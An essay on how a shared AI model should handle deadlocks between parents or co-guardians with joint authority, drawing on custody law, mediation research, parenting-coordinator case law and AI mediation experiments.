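Breaking the tie meant that the child received a vaccine before the mother had filed her appeal. Her case could continue only because the order also covered boosters. A higher court could have changed the rules for later doses but couldn't have undone the first. In Iowa, the children went without vaccination for two years, as their father wanted, while the courts worked out whether they could hear the case. Neither procedure kept both outcomes open until the final ruling.

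### Which state of affairs counts as the existing one

Suppose Mia had moved to the new school last year, and this week's form would return her to her old one. Ana wants the assistant to send it and Ben doesn't. Their views about the two schools are the same as before, and so are the facts about Mia's bus ride and friends. But if the assistant waits past Friday, Mia now stays at the new school, as Ben wants.

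| Mia's situation | If the form stays unsent after Friday | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|
| At the old school; the form moves her to the new one | She stays at the old school | Ana |
| At the new school; the form moves her back | She stays at the new school | Ben |
| Her present school closes this summer | The district assigns her a place | Depends on the district's rule |

The last row has no existing arrangement to preserve. If the district places children by home address, the child's placement may depend on which parent's address the district has on file.

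The Venechuk case shows how much the starting point can matter even to judges who examine the evidence. The girl lived with her mother, a minute or two by car from the school in Riceville, but attended school in St. Ansgar, about 25 minutes away by car and much longer by bus. Her father offered to drive her. The trial judge found that most of the evidence on each side "ends up being countered by another fact", put weight on stability, and kept her in St. Ansgar, where she was doing well. The Iowa Supreme Court agreed.

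McDonald, dissenting on this part, had a different starting point. He wrote that when one parent has physical care, the default is that the child goes to school where she lives. On that view, the long trip to St. Ansgar needed justifying. The parents had also disagreed about the date from which to measure change. The mother chose 2018, before she moved to Riceville, and the father chose 2020, when she already lived there.

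A designer has to define the status quo before a dispute, or one parent can create it. Ben could enroll Mia at the new school while she is staying with him in August and then ask the assistant to leave everything alone. The safer baseline is the last arrangement that both parents accepted or a court ordered. The time Mia has spent at the school may eventually have to count too, because moving her after two years would be a new disruption, however she got there.

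Some things will also happen unless somebody stops them, so doing nothing isn't always cautious. Suppose both parents approved a vaccination appointment for Mia last month, and Ben changes his mind the day before it. If the assistant does nothing, Mia gets the vaccine. Asking the clinic to postpone for a week is more cautious, even though it is an action, because it leaves both outcomes possible.

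### Waiting without letting the deadline decide

The assistant can do a good deal while it carries out neither instruction, as long as each interim measure leaves both parents' requested outcomes possible. Iowa's courts have something similar. Voss reports a judge's view that, while a request to change custody is pending, a court may be able to stop one parent from acting alone until it holds a hearing. An order to go ahead with the disputed decision might conflict with the Frazier ruling. Courts may also be able to make temporary orders when the need is urgent, and the new arbitration act provides for them if an arbitrator can't act in time.

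As soon as the assistant has the second instruction about the transfer form, perhaps on Monday, it should tell both parents that they disagree, that the form is due on Friday, and that if they do nothing Mia will stay at her present school, as Ana wants. The last part may annoy Ana, but it is true, and Ben needs to know it while he can still call a lawyer.

Next it asks the school for an extension long enough for the parents to take their next step. Mary and Shannon's decree required the other parent to be available for mediation within two weeks of a request, or as soon afterwards as the mediator had an opening. If Ana and Ben have a similar clause, an extension until the following Monday would be too short. The assistant needn't describe the argument to the school, only explain that both parents must agree and haven't yet done so.

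If the school won't extend the deadline, it may be willing to reserve a place while Mia keeps her present one. The assistant should check whether the reservation costs anything, whether the parents can cancel it, and whether the new school will notify the old one. If the school treats a reservation as an acceptance, or asks for a signature confirming that both parents consent to the transfer, the assistant shouldn't make one unless both parents agree.

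Ana could fairly object that these steps help Ben, because she needs nothing from the school and every extra day keeps his option open. But an extension doesn't change Mia's school. It removes an advantage that the school's paperwork schedule gave Ana, which was unrelated to Mia's interests. Her objection is a good reason to have both parents approve such measures when they set up the assistant, and to allow only one extension unless they agree to more. Otherwise Ben could keep Mia's schooling uncertain for months, which would be bad for her whichever school is better.

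The wait also needs an end date and a next step. When the date arrives, the assistant applies whatever default rule the parents have adopted, or passes the dispute to someone who can settle it.

If the school refuses both requests, the parents have no tie-breaker, and nobody with authority can decide by Friday, the assistant should leave the form unsent, because Ben can't authorize the transfer alone in Iowa. Mia then stays where she is, which is what Ana wanted. The assistant can't prevent that without taking a power it doesn't have, but it can record that the transfer lapsed because the parents didn't agree. A record saying that they decided against the transfer would be false, and Ana could use it in the next dispute.

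The vaccination has no deadline, so no outside event will force anyone to deal with the question, and waiting can look harmless because Ana can ask again tomorrow. Mary and Shannon's dispute went on for two years. The assistant has to set a deadline itself, perhaps two weeks from the first disagreement, or sooner if the clinic reports an outbreak. If Ben still objects then, he should have to say so again. If he doesn't reply, the assistant still can't book the appointment, but his silence isn't a reason to delay passing the dispute on.

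For Otto, the assistant could ask the care home to hold the room for a week. If the home charges for this, the money is probably Otto's, and someone with authority over his finances has to approve the payment. Otto would spend that week at home with the help he has now. Carla and Dev may be able to agree on extra visits from a carer during that time, even though they disagree about where he should live. But a trial stay at the care home would move him, and Dev could reasonably see that as making the decision.

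A company shouldn't rely on the chat model's judgment to manage the wait. The tests by Yang and colleagues don't show whether a model would wait when two people with equal authority contradict each other, how long it would wait, or what it would tell them meanwhile. Ordinary software can start a timer when the second instruction arrives, send both parents the same notice, and block the disputed action until the date they chose. The model can then help with the letter to the school.

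## Helping the two to agree, and passing the dispute on

If Ana and Ben still disagree when the waiting period runs out, someone has to take the dispute further. In family practice, one parent usually starts by giving the other notice of the decision, and they discuss it for a limited time. If that fails, they see a mediator, a neutral person who helps them negotiate but can't impose a result. After that, the dispute goes to someone with the power to decide it, such as an arbitrator, and finally to a court.

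Strictly speaking, only the steps after mediation are escalation, because a mediator has no authority to settle the dispute. If neither parent gives way, it remains unresolved.

### New Mexico's seven ways to settle a major decision

New Mexico's law on joint custody sets out much of this sequence. Under New Mexico Statutes' *Joint custody; standards for determination; parenting plan* (2023), neither parent may make a major change in a child's life until they have discussed it and agreed. If they can't agree, nothing changes until they resolve the matter in one of seven ways:

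1. The parents reach agreement.
2. They go to family counseling, conciliation or mediation.
3. They agree to submit the dispute to binding arbitration.
4. One parent gets ultimate responsibility for that area of decisions.
5. Joint custody ends and one parent gets sole custody.
6. The court refers the dispute to a master, an official who hears such matters for the judge.
7. The district court decides.

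The statute doesn't rank these options, though ending joint custody is far more drastic than having a judge pick a school. A 1984 New Mexico ruling, *Strosnider v. Strosnider*, held that when counselors, mediators and arbitrators have all failed, a court may make the disputed decision itself without changing the parents' legal status, or it may reconsider custody. An assistant should list the milder option first. In Iowa, a parent whose decree doesn't mention the subject may only be able to ask the court to end joint custody.

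Under the same statute's guidelines, a child's school district should not change unless the parents agree or have resolved the matter, and neither parent may arrange major elective medical treatment alone. It's arguable whether a routine vaccination counts. Recreational activities from the time of the marriage should continue "with the child's agreement", so Mia would have some say in whether she keeps swimming, though the statute doesn't cover which day.

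New Mexico is one of 20 states whose statutes let a court write a procedure for future disputes into the parents' custody order, according to Voss. Six states let a court require parents to take future deadlocks to a third party whose decision binds them: Colorado, Florida, Idaho, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee and Vermont are in both groups, so 24 states have at least one of the two provisions.

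In most of the six, the parents must consent to the clause, which Voss sees as an obvious problem when they already can't agree. The disputes section of Iowa's standard parenting plan forms offers only mediation and help from third parties. Voss also argues that Iowa courts can't force unwilling parents into arbitration after the Frazier ruling, because a court can't hand over a power it doesn't have.

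Parents who accept arbitration can still disagree about who the arbitrator should be. If they do, a New Mexico rule reproduced by WomensLaw has the court appoint a lawyer who has practiced for at least the last five years, three of them in family law. Ana and Ben could similarly name someone to choose an arbitrator if they can't.

| Step | Who decides | Can one parent block it? | Does it always end the dispute? |
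|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Both parents | Yes | No |
| Mediation | Both parents | Yes, by refusing to settle | No |
| Arbitration | The arbitrator | Usually, by not consenting | Yes, if the arbitrator has power over the question |
| Court | A judge | No | Yes, if the court has power over the question |

Unless the parents have already agreed to an arbitrator, a parent who likes things as they are can usually hold out until the dispute reaches a court. So when Ana and Ben set up the assistant, they should agree on who will decide if they can't.

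### Guardians return to the court that appointed them

Carla and Dev have a clearer way to settle their dispute than most parents because a court already supervises their case. In North Carolina, the clerk of superior court appoints guardians and keeps authority over them. According to Pierce Law's *Can my spouse and I both be appointed as guardians*, an interested person can ask the clerk to resolve a dispute between co-guardians, adjust their authority or replace one of them. Carla can therefore ask for a decision about the care home without seeking sole guardianship.

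The Utah Judiciary suggests mediation for disagreements about a guardianship and, if that fails, asking the court to review the guardian's actions. It also tells guardians to talk to the protected person, when that person can understand, and to try to do what they ask if it won't cause harm. Carla and Dev should therefore find out what Otto wants before either of them petitions the court.

The assistant can find the case number, collect the care home's offer and list the dates. Carla or Dev then has to sign the petition, and the assistant should give both of them the same papers.

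### How often mediation produces agreement

In the best-known experiment on custody mediation, Emery and Wyer (1987) randomly assigned 71 families with contested custody cases in Charlottesville, Virginia, to mediation or litigation. The mediated cases settled more quickly and more often ended in joint legal custody, and fathers who mediated were more satisfied than fathers who litigated. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Child-Informed Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2013) described the experiment as the only published study of its kind.

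Lecture slides from Effective Child Therapy compare how far mothers and fathers felt they had "won". Among families who litigated, the two parents' ratings had a correlation of −0.47, so when one parent felt like a winner, the other tended not to. Among families who mediated, the correlation was +0.33.

Later numbers come mostly from Australia, where since 2006 separating parents have had to attempt mediation before going to court. *Participation, agreement and reduced acrimony through family mediation* (Heard, Lohan and colleagues) cites a 2009 survey in which 57% of 860 parents using mediation services reached full or partial agreement about parenting. In a 2014 survey of separated parents generally, 47% of those who attempted mediation reached agreement. The 2014 figure excludes partial agreements and includes people whose former partner refused to attend.

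In as many as half of the mediation cases that one parent starts in Australia, the parents never meet because the other parent declines. A company that builds mediation into its assistant should expect refusals too.

Mediation is popular, but there is little research on it. Ballard and colleagues report that a 2010 meta-analysis comparing mediation with litigation had only five studies to combine. It found a small-to-medium advantage for mediation in parents' satisfaction, their understanding of their children's needs and their relationship with each other. SBU's *Divorce mediation*, a December 2020 literature search by a Swedish government agency, found 11 individual studies of mediation in custody disputes but no systematic review that the agency considered relevant. The quality of mediation also varies a lot. According to the Effective Child Therapy slides, "mediation" in some courts means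 an hour with an untrained worker.

### Whether the children do better

Mia benefits from an agreement between her parents only if its terms are good for her, and much of the research on family mediation never measured whether agreements were good for the children. According to *Rethinking Family Mediation* (2025), early Western studies mostly looked at settlement rates, cost, the benefits of the process and client satisfaction.

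The Charlottesville families are an exception, because researchers went back to them after 12 years. *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (Emery, 2001) reports data from 52 parents who had mediated and 48 who hadn't. In the mediation group, 30% of the parents who didn't live with their children saw them at least once a week, compared with 9% in the other group, and 15% had seen them once or not at all in the past year, compared with 39%. The parents who had mediated had also changed their arrangements more often, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.3, which the paper attributes mostly to greater cooperation and flexibility. The extra involvement didn't bring more conflict between the parents.

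These are large differences for a short intervention, but the study found no difference in the mental health of the children or the parents. More contact with a father is probably good for most children, though it doesn't necessarily mean they are doing better.

A more recent trial compared litigation with two forms of mediation for parents who reported high levels of violence between them. One was shuttle mediation, in which the mediator moves between parents in separate rooms, and the other was mediation by video with everyone present. The early results favored mediation, but *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) found no significant differences a year later in child functioning, parenting quality, conflict between the parents or returns to court. Both forms of mediation had trained staff and safety procedures that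 an app doesn't have. Coercion is a reason to skip joint discussion.

Mediators have also tried to bring the child into the process. Ballard and colleagues randomly assigned families at an Indiana law school clinic to ordinary mediation or to one of two child-focused versions. In one version, a consultant gave the parents general information about children and divorce. In the other, the consultant interviewed the children, who were between 5 and 17, and told the parents what they had learned. Of the 69 cases in the analysis, 57 produced a full or partial agreement, and the rates were similar for ordinary and child-focused mediation. But the child-focused agreements gave more time to the parent the child didn't live with, and more often included terms about communication and others that the researchers expected to help children.

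That trial looked only at immediate results. An earlier Australian study of 181 families followed the children for four years. At the end, those whose families had received the version with interviews felt less "caught in the middle". However, the families weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers had screened out some parents who seemed unable to consider their children's needs.

All of this supports offering Ana and Ben mediation, but not telling them that a mediated answer will be better for Mia. Mediation often works and tends to be faster than litigation, and there's little sign that children do worse. Most of these studies concerned whole custody arrangements after a separation, so they are only indirect evidence about two parents who already share custody and can't agree on one form.

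### AI as a go-between

The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) was an early attempt to use a language model to help people find common ground. It collected the private opinions of group members who disagreed and drafted statements that all of them might accept. According to the summary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved closer to agreement. Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a decision about one child, because the statement can leave out whatever people still disagree about.

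Two studies from 2026 are closer to a dispute between two people. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in an argument over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Each pair had no mediator, an untrained human mediator, or an AI mediator built on GPT-5 models. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the untrained humans did, and it suggested more trade-offs. Its advantage in helping the two sides find deals good for both was only marginally significant.

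The buyer in every pair was also an AI, so only one side of each dispute was a person. The human mediators were other recruits from the same website, and professional family mediators would be a much harder comparison. The mediators could see how many points each side gave to each issue, and nobody has such a list for Ana and Ben.

Yang and Nyarko did study real pairs of people, with 344 participants negotiating the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had reached a deal, a model (GPT-4.1) interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both people accepted it, which happened 87% of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without this help. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that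 the pair hadn't thought of.

Older software had done much worse at the same job. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could be improved, but only 21 ended up with a better one. The pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves. A complete draft that needs only a yes from each side is less work for people who are tired of arguing. It also suits joint authority, because neither parent can use it to overrule the other.

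The experiment is a poor guide to an impasse, however, because the negotiators already had a deal to fall back on. Yang and Nyarko argue that this is why people would speak freely. Once the price is fixed, a buyer can admit to being in a hurry without being charged more. Ana and Ben have no deal yet. If Ana privately tells the assistant that she would accept the transfer as long as Ben did all the driving, and the next proposal includes that condition, Ben can guess what she said and how close she is to giving in.

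Neither experiment included a third person affected by the outcome. The buyer and seller of a domain name are the best judges of whether a deal suits them, so an 87% acceptance rate is good evidence that the deals did. The same rate among parents would show that the parents liked the proposals, but not whether the proposals were good for the child.

Some parents already want help of this kind. In *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026), parents imagined an AI that would notice when one of them was carrying too much of the load and prompt the other to help. Commercial co-parenting apps do less. OurFamilyWizard, for instance, can flag hostile wording before a parent sends a message. In the nearest experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, from 2023, a model rephrased one person's messages in heated political conversations. This improved the other person's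 experience but changed nobody's views. Politer messages may help by keeping Ana and Ben talking for longer, but the two could still disagree about the school.

To find out whether a mediating assistant leaves parents satisfied, a test would have to ask the parents. Having AI agents play them and another AI score the result would be cheaper, but the score might be unreliable. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), an AI judge agreed fairly well with legal experts about the risk of a lawsuit (a kappa of 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly about whether the parties were satisfied (0.358). The experts agreed no better with one another about satisfaction (0.344).

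For now, a shared assistant should play a supporting role. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) reports that specialists in online dispute resolution call technology a "fourth party" that works beside the mediator, and that they use AI for tasks such as drafting documents and joint agreements. Ana and Ben's assistant can suggest a draft if both ask for one, and leave the mediating to a person.

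### When to escalate, and to whom

Most disagreements should never reach a mediator. *Predictors of Engagement in Family Mediation* cites an estimate that 60% to 70% of separated parents reach an acceptable agreement about their children on their own. An assistant that proposed a mediator every time two messages conflicted would be a nuisance and might turn a passing difference into a formal dispute.

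The assistant should move a dispute to the next step only when the decision needs both parents, a specific action is blocked, and the agreed time for discussion has run out. Small joint decisions can go on a list that the parents review together each month. A settled question stays settled unless there are new facts.

When there is an outside deadline, the assistant should work backwards from the last day on which a decision would be useful. If the school will hold the form for 14 days and the first mediation appointment is in 10, the parents have at most 10 days to talk before mediation, and someone has to book the appointment today.

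If the parents have named nobody to help them, the assistant can go through the following in order:

1. **The custody order.** It may require mediation or name a person or service.
2. **A mediator both accept.** The assistant sends five names from the court's list, and each parent may cross out two. At least one name always remains. If several do, the parents take whoever is free first.
3. **An arbitrator,** if both parents consent in writing and local law allows it. A parenting coordinator can sometimes fill this role, within whatever limits the court has set.
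4. **The court.** Either parent can apply. The assistant tells both of them which court it is and what it can rule on.

The assistant should never choose who settles the dispute itself. Mia's grandmother or her teacher might give a wise answer, but neither has authority over the parents, and by choosing between them the assistant could in effect choose the outcome.

Whoever takes on the dispute needs a short account of it. One page is enough:

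- the question, in one sentence that a yes or no can answer
- the facts that both parents accept, with the school's letter attached
- the date by which someone must decide, and what happens to Mia if nobody does
- each parent's view in their own words, up to 150 words each
- what they have already tried
- the part of the custody order that applies

The page contains no recommendation and no score for how reasonable each parent has been. Both parents approve the shared parts, and each controls only their own statement. Requiring joint approval could easily cause a second impasse, since a parent who wants delay can object to every sentence. If they still disagree about a "fact" after 24 hours, the assistant removes it from the shared part, either parent can put it in their own statement, and neither can delay the page any further.

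If Ben doesn't answer at all, the assistant sends two reminders a day apart, using a second channel if it has one. If he still doesn't reply, his silence isn't consent, and mediation is impossible without him, so the assistant passes the dispute to whoever can decide it. It notes on the page that Ben hasn't replied and gives the dates of the messages. In Australia, a parent needs a related document before filing in court, a certificate showing that they made a genuine effort at mediation or that mediation wasn't suitable. The assistant's dated record has no such legal force, but Ana could show it to a judge who asks what she tried.

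### Cost, delay and persistence

These steps can cost money, and a parent with a good salary can afford more of them. Mediation can be cheap: the Charlottesville program was free, and the Indiana clinic mostly served low-income families who needed free legal help. Arbitrators and lawyers cost more, and no setting in an app will make court affordable, so the parent who can pay for a hearing has the advantage, as in the bargaining example. The parents can reduce this advantage by agreeing at the start to use a free or subsidized service first and to share any arbitrator's fee in proportion to income.

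A parent may also treat the early steps as a formality. Heard and colleagues followed 704 Australian parents, 126 of whom said one reason they attended mediation was to get the certificate for court. Even these parents were often satisfied with the process, reached some agreement and felt less hostile afterwards. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only clients who stayed in the study for a year, and they may have been more cooperative than those who didn't.

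Setting a fixed date for each step and skipping any step that can't finish in time both limit what a parent can gain by stalling. If mediation can't happen before the school needs an answer and a court can hear the case sooner, Ben should be able to go straight to court where the law allows it.

If one parent escalates every dispute, a cap would help, such as two disputes per parent every three months, with exceptions for health and real deadlines. The cap will occasionally stop a parent who has good reason to escalate a third. That parent can still call a mediator without the assistant, so the cap limits only how much work the assistant does.

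A more basic worry is that pushing families toward agreement can leave the child out. *Mapping Paths to Family Justice* argues that attempts to replace lawyers and courts with mediation have had unintended consequences, many of which risk harming children's agency and interests. An assistant's procedure should therefore never be the only one available. A parent should be able to seek urgent help from a court without finishing the steps first, and the assistant shouldn't present an agreement as proof that the decision is safe.

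### The message about the school form

Suppose Ana and Ben's decree names Mia's present school and requires mediation before either of them goes to court. On Monday, when the assistant has both instructions, it sends this to both parents at the same moment:

> You disagree about Mia's school transfer form, which is due on Friday at 5 p.m. Ben has asked me to send it, and Ana has asked me not to. Your custody order gives you an equal say about schools, so I won't send it unless you both agree or a court decides. I'm not recommending either school. If nothing changes by Friday, Mia will stay at her present school, as Ana wants. I have asked the school for two more weeks and will tell you both as soon as it answers. I have attached the school's letter and the blank form. Could you talk to each other by 8 p.m. on Wednesday? If you still disagree then, the next step under your decree is mediation.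 The mediator can't decide for you. The county service has a free appointment on Thursday of next week. Could you both tell me by Wednesday whether you can go? If mediation fails, either of you can ask the court to rule, because your decree names Mia's school. A lawyer can tell you how long that would take. If one of you doesn't reply, I won't treat that as a yes, but the other can still go on to the next step.

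The message deliberately leaves out the parents' reasons. Summarizing those reasons would give Ana and Ben something new to argue about on the first day, and each can explain their own view better than the assistant can.

If the school refuses the extension, the mediation appointment will come too late for this form. The assistant should say so the same day and ask whether the school takes transfers later in the year. If the decree didn't mention schools, the assistant would have to make the paragraph about the court blunter, telling Ben that an Iowa court probably can't settle this one question for him and that he should see a lawyer before Friday.

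## Whether the assistant may decide: the parenting coordinator's limited mandate

A parenting coordinator can settle some small disputes that few parents would take to a judge, such as which day Mia has her swimming class. Many of these disputes are about bookings that a shared assistant already makes, so a company might want the assistant to decide them too. But a coordinator's power is limited and subject to safeguards, several of which an assistant would lack.

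### How a coordinator moves from helping to deciding

The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC), a professional body for people who work with family courts, revised its *Guidelines for Parenting Coordination* in 2019. The guidelines are aspirational and have no legal force of their own, but some courts require coordinators to follow them.

Suppose Ana and Ben have a coordinator called Ruth. She needs a written appointment that defines what she may decide (Guideline VI). When Ana raises the swimming class, Ruth first tries to help them agree. If that fails, she must tell both parents in writing that she will now decide the question (Guideline IV.C). She then hears from both and gives them a written decision with reasons. She may not change custody or substantially change the parenting plan (Guideline XI).

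The written notice matters because people talk differently to a helper than to a judge, but it may come too late. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Judicial District 2 Pilot Project* (2025), a manual for testing parenting coordination in one courtroom, includes a sample agreement that lets the coordinator rely on anything the parents disclosed while they were still trying to agree. If Ben has already admitted that he prefers Saturdays because of his work schedule, Ruth can use that admission.

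The manual's sample order also requires the coordinator, except in an emergency, to give ten days' notice of a hearing and to decide within 30 days once all the evidence is in. The decision binds the parents as soon as the coordinator signs it. Either parent has 15 days to ask a judge to hear the dispute afresh, and the decision stays in force meanwhile.

Coordinators may decide a long list of mostly domestic matters. A 2023 Ohio order lists 22, including bedtimes, diet, haircuts, tattoos, summer camp, passports, and "sports, lessons and recreation". Mia's swimming class would clearly be covered. Her school transfer might not be, because the Ohio order includes school placement but the Nebraska manual forbids coordinators to change it.

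### Consent, review and the limits on delegation

The traditional objection to coordinators is that a judge may not hand judicial power to someone else. *Parenting Coordination Law in the U.S. and Canada*, the 2020 review, explains that this prohibition was once absolute but now varies from place to place. The review counted 21 states and two Canadian provinces with statutes or rules on appointing coordinators. None of these jurisdictions lets a coordinator change custody or a court order without review by a judge.

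Massachusetts had no such statute or rule when its highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, considered the objection in *Bower v. Bournay-Bower* (2014). A judge had ordered divorced parents to take every dispute about custody and visits to a coordinator before going to court, and had made the coordinator's decisions binding. The mother had objected from the start. The high court accepted that judges may refer parents to a coordinator in suitable cases, but held that a judge can't force a parent to accept a coordinator's binding decisions, because parents have a right to go to court.

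The ruling left open whether parents could agree to give a coordinator that power. *SJC Authorizes Parenting Coordinators* (Massachusetts Bar Association, 2014), a comment by divorce mediators, expressed deep unease about competent parents handing over decisions about their own children.

Three years later, in *Leon v. Cormier* (2017), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld an agreement of this kind. The parents had agreed in their divorce settlement that a coordinator's decisions would bind them unless a court changed them. The coordinator named two police stations for handing over the children and limited ordinary emails to Tuesdays. The mother broke the email rule 70 times and used the wrong police station 15 times, and a judge found her in contempt. The appeals court upheld that finding because both parents had consented in advance, either could have asked a judge to change the coordinator's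 decisions, and the coordinator had changed only logistics.

Other courts have set similar limits. According to Justia's *Bautista v. Picone*, Nevada's supreme court held that a judge could not let a coordinator make substantive changes to custody. Fox Rothschild's *No, Parent Coordinators Cannot Calculate Child Support and Arrears* (2026) reports that a New Jersey appeals court found it improper for a coordinator to recalculate child support retroactively and for the trial court to adopt the result. In Iowa, where Ana and Ben live, a 2012 ruling reproduced by Justia overturned a contempt finding against a father because the visitation order he had disobeyed improperly delegated the court's authority.

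Montiel (2015), in *Out on a Limb*, suggests how a court without a statute or rule can stay within these limits. The coordinator should only help carry out terms that the court has already set. The parents should consent, or the judge should find that the case is high-conflict. A judge must also be able to meaningfully review any decision.

Where legislatures or courts have written rules, the parents' consent to a coordinator's appointment isn't always necessary. *Tex. Fam. Code § 153.605* (VictimLaw, 2025) lets a Texas court appoint a coordinator on its own initiative after a hearing and specific findings. The Indiana courts' *Indiana Parenting Time Guidelines* require a judge who does this to explain why in writing. *Administrative Order No. 2025-85* (Arizona Supreme Court, 2025) requires both parents to agree to the appointment, the fees and the length of the term, and to be bound by the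 coordinator's decisions. According to *Fundamentals of Parenting Coordination* (Carter, 2020), Canadian courts in British Columbia and Prince Edward Island can appoint a coordinator against a parent's wishes, while Ontario and Alberta rely on private agreements.

| Place | Can a court appoint a coordinator without both parents' consent? | What the coordinator issues |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No | Binding decisions |
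| Massachusetts | Yes, but without binding power | Binding decisions only if both parents agreed to them |
| Illinois | Yes | "Recommendations" that parents must follow until a judge rules otherwise |
| Indiana | Yes, with written reasons | Recommendations |
| British Columbia | Yes | Decisions, as an arbitrator |

The word "recommendation" can mislead. In *In re Marriage of Jones* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2024), a father argued that the order in his case could not let a parenting coordinator make decisions, because the state's rule allowed coordinators only to recommend. The court saw little difference between a decision that takes effect at once and a recommendation that parents must obey at once. A company that says its assistant only makes suggestions should likewise expect people to see little difference between suggesting and deciding if the assistant then books whatever it suggested.

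The father won on two other points. The order had made the coordinator's decisions harder to overturn than the state rule allowed, and had declared that the parents waived their rights to due process, or fair procedure. The court held that only the person who has such a right can waive it, and must do so knowingly and voluntarily. Both faulty clauses came from a standard form used throughout the county, and the proposed coordinator had refused to work without it. An app's built-in mandate would also be a standard form, with the same wording for every family.

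Consent can also give a coordinator more authority than a parent expects. In *Abdelaziz v. Lugo* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), a mother with sole custody had agreed to an order whose 22 entries ended with "any other parenting issues". An addendum let the coordinator expand the father's time with the children, which the parents' plan limited to four supervised hours every Sunday. About a year later, the coordinator ended the supervision, citing favorable reports from the visit supervisors. The mother objected that this exceeded the coordinator's authority, but she attached emails without the sworn statement that the court required. The trial court rejected her objection without a hearing, and the appeals court upheld the result, partly because she had signed the addendum.

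That may have been the right outcome for the children, but it is a poor model for an assistant, because the catch-all entry has no clear limit and a parent could lose the right to object through a paperwork mistake.

### A recommendation that overrode a father's final say

A coordinator's mandate can also conflict with a family's existing tie-breaking rule. In *Sprague v. Shipley* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2014), a court had appointed a coordinator in August 2012 to make recommendations on disputes, including those about schooling. At the time, the parents shared decisions about education and neither had the final say. In October the court gave the father the final say on schooling if the parents couldn't agree, and it also reaffirmed the coordinator's appointment.

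The following February, the parents met with the coordinator twice about where their son should go to middle school. The mother wanted the school that most of his classmates would attend, and the father preferred a more demanding charter school. The coordinator found both choices reasonable and recommended the mother's, citing familiarity and social support. The father objected that the decision was his, but the judge made the recommendation an order.

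The appeals court vacated the order. Once the parents had tried in good faith to agree and failed, the father had the authority to choose, and adopting the coordinator's recommendation nullified that authority. The specific grant to him prevailed over the general instruction to cooperate with the coordinator. The mother could still ask a court to change his final say if he used it against the children's interests.

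The decision isn't binding precedent, but its reasoning seems sound, even if the coordinator picked the better school. If a court order gives Ben the final say on schools, as in the set-up form described earlier, an assistant that compared two schools and chose the one he didn't would be making the same mistake. It has to check for an existing tie-breaker before it compares the schools.

### What studies of parenting coordination have measured

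At least a few randomized trials have tested mediation. *Critical Review of Research Evidence of Parenting Coordination's Effectiveness* (Deutsch, Misca and Ajoku, 2018) found a small number of studies of parenting coordination published between 2000 and 2017. Their quality varied, and the review concluded that there was "no robust evidence" that parenting coordination works in practice.

The most encouraging results concern the courts' workload. *Duel or Dual* (Brewster, Beck and colleagues, 2011) found fewer motions, hearings, documents for court staff to process and judge-ordered changes to agreements when families had coordinators. It was a pilot study that used divorce files from a small sample in one jurisdiction. The files record motions, but parents who stopped filing them may have carried on the same arguments in front of the coordinator.

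To evaluate a court program in Washington, D.C., researchers surveyed parents when they entered it and again at least six months later about conflict, cooperation and the children's behavior. *Perspectives of Mothers, Fathers, and Parenting Coordinators Concerning the Process and Impact* (McHale, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that each follow-up analysis could include only 5 to 16 people, most of whom had skipped some questions. The evaluation found no good evidence of improvement, but with so few answers it could easily have missed a real improvement.

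Before-and-after comparisons like this can also overstate a coordinator's effect, because families tend to get one when things are at their worst, and some would probably have calmed down anyway. To measure how much the coordinator helped, a study would need to include similar families without one.

In a small pilot, McHale and colleagues interviewed 12 coordinators, 11 mothers and 8 fathers from 14 cases about how things were before and after coordination. Larger samples have mostly consisted of professionals. Saini, Belcher-Timme and Nau (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Perspective on the Role, Functions, and Effectiveness of Parenting Coordination*, surveyed 289 professionals about the process and its perceived outcomes. People who do this work know it well, but they also have a reason to view it favorably.

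Nebraska's manual claims that coordination lowers costs and serves children better, but the pilot's evaluation was still collecting data when the manual came out. Coordination may well save courts time, but whether it helps children is unknown. A company can't justify letting an assistant decide by citing the success of human coordinators, because researchers haven't established it.

### The case for letting the assistant decide small things

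Speed is the most obvious advantage. An assistant could decide the same evening, while notice and deliberation under Nebraska's sample order could take 40 days, more than half of a ten-week swimming term.

An assistant would also be far cheaper than a parenting coordinator. The *Parenting Coordinator* page of the Domestic Relations Court in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, lists a fee of $250 an hour unless the parties agree otherwise. Two hours of calls and emails about the swimming class would cost $500, probably more than the class. Parents who can't afford that have to keep arguing or give in.

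An assistant could also be more consistent than a human coordinator, who might judge similar requests differently when tired or irritated. If Ana asks to move a class in March and Ben asks to move one in September, the assistant can apply the same written test to both requests and show both parents how it reached each result.

*Leon v. Cormier* gives this some legal support, since the court enforced advance consent to another party's decisions about logistics. But a judge could enforce that coordinator's decisions. If the assistant moves the class and Ben phones the pool to move it back, he isn't in contempt of court.

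### The case against

Ruth would hold a professional license that she could lose. Nebraska's pilot accepts only licensed lawyers with five years of family law experience and special training as coordinators. Courts can remove a coordinator, and Arizona has a formal complaint process. The assistant has no license, and a parent who thinks it decided unfairly can write to customer support.

The assistant also has too many other roles to act as coordinator. The Nebraska manual bars anyone who has served a family in another formal role, such as therapist or mediator, from becoming its coordinator, even if both parents consent. A shared assistant might help Ana word her message on Monday and then rule on that message on Thursday. Ruth couldn't solve the problem by passing her decisions to the assistant, because the manual lets coordinators delegate only initial screening and scheduling.

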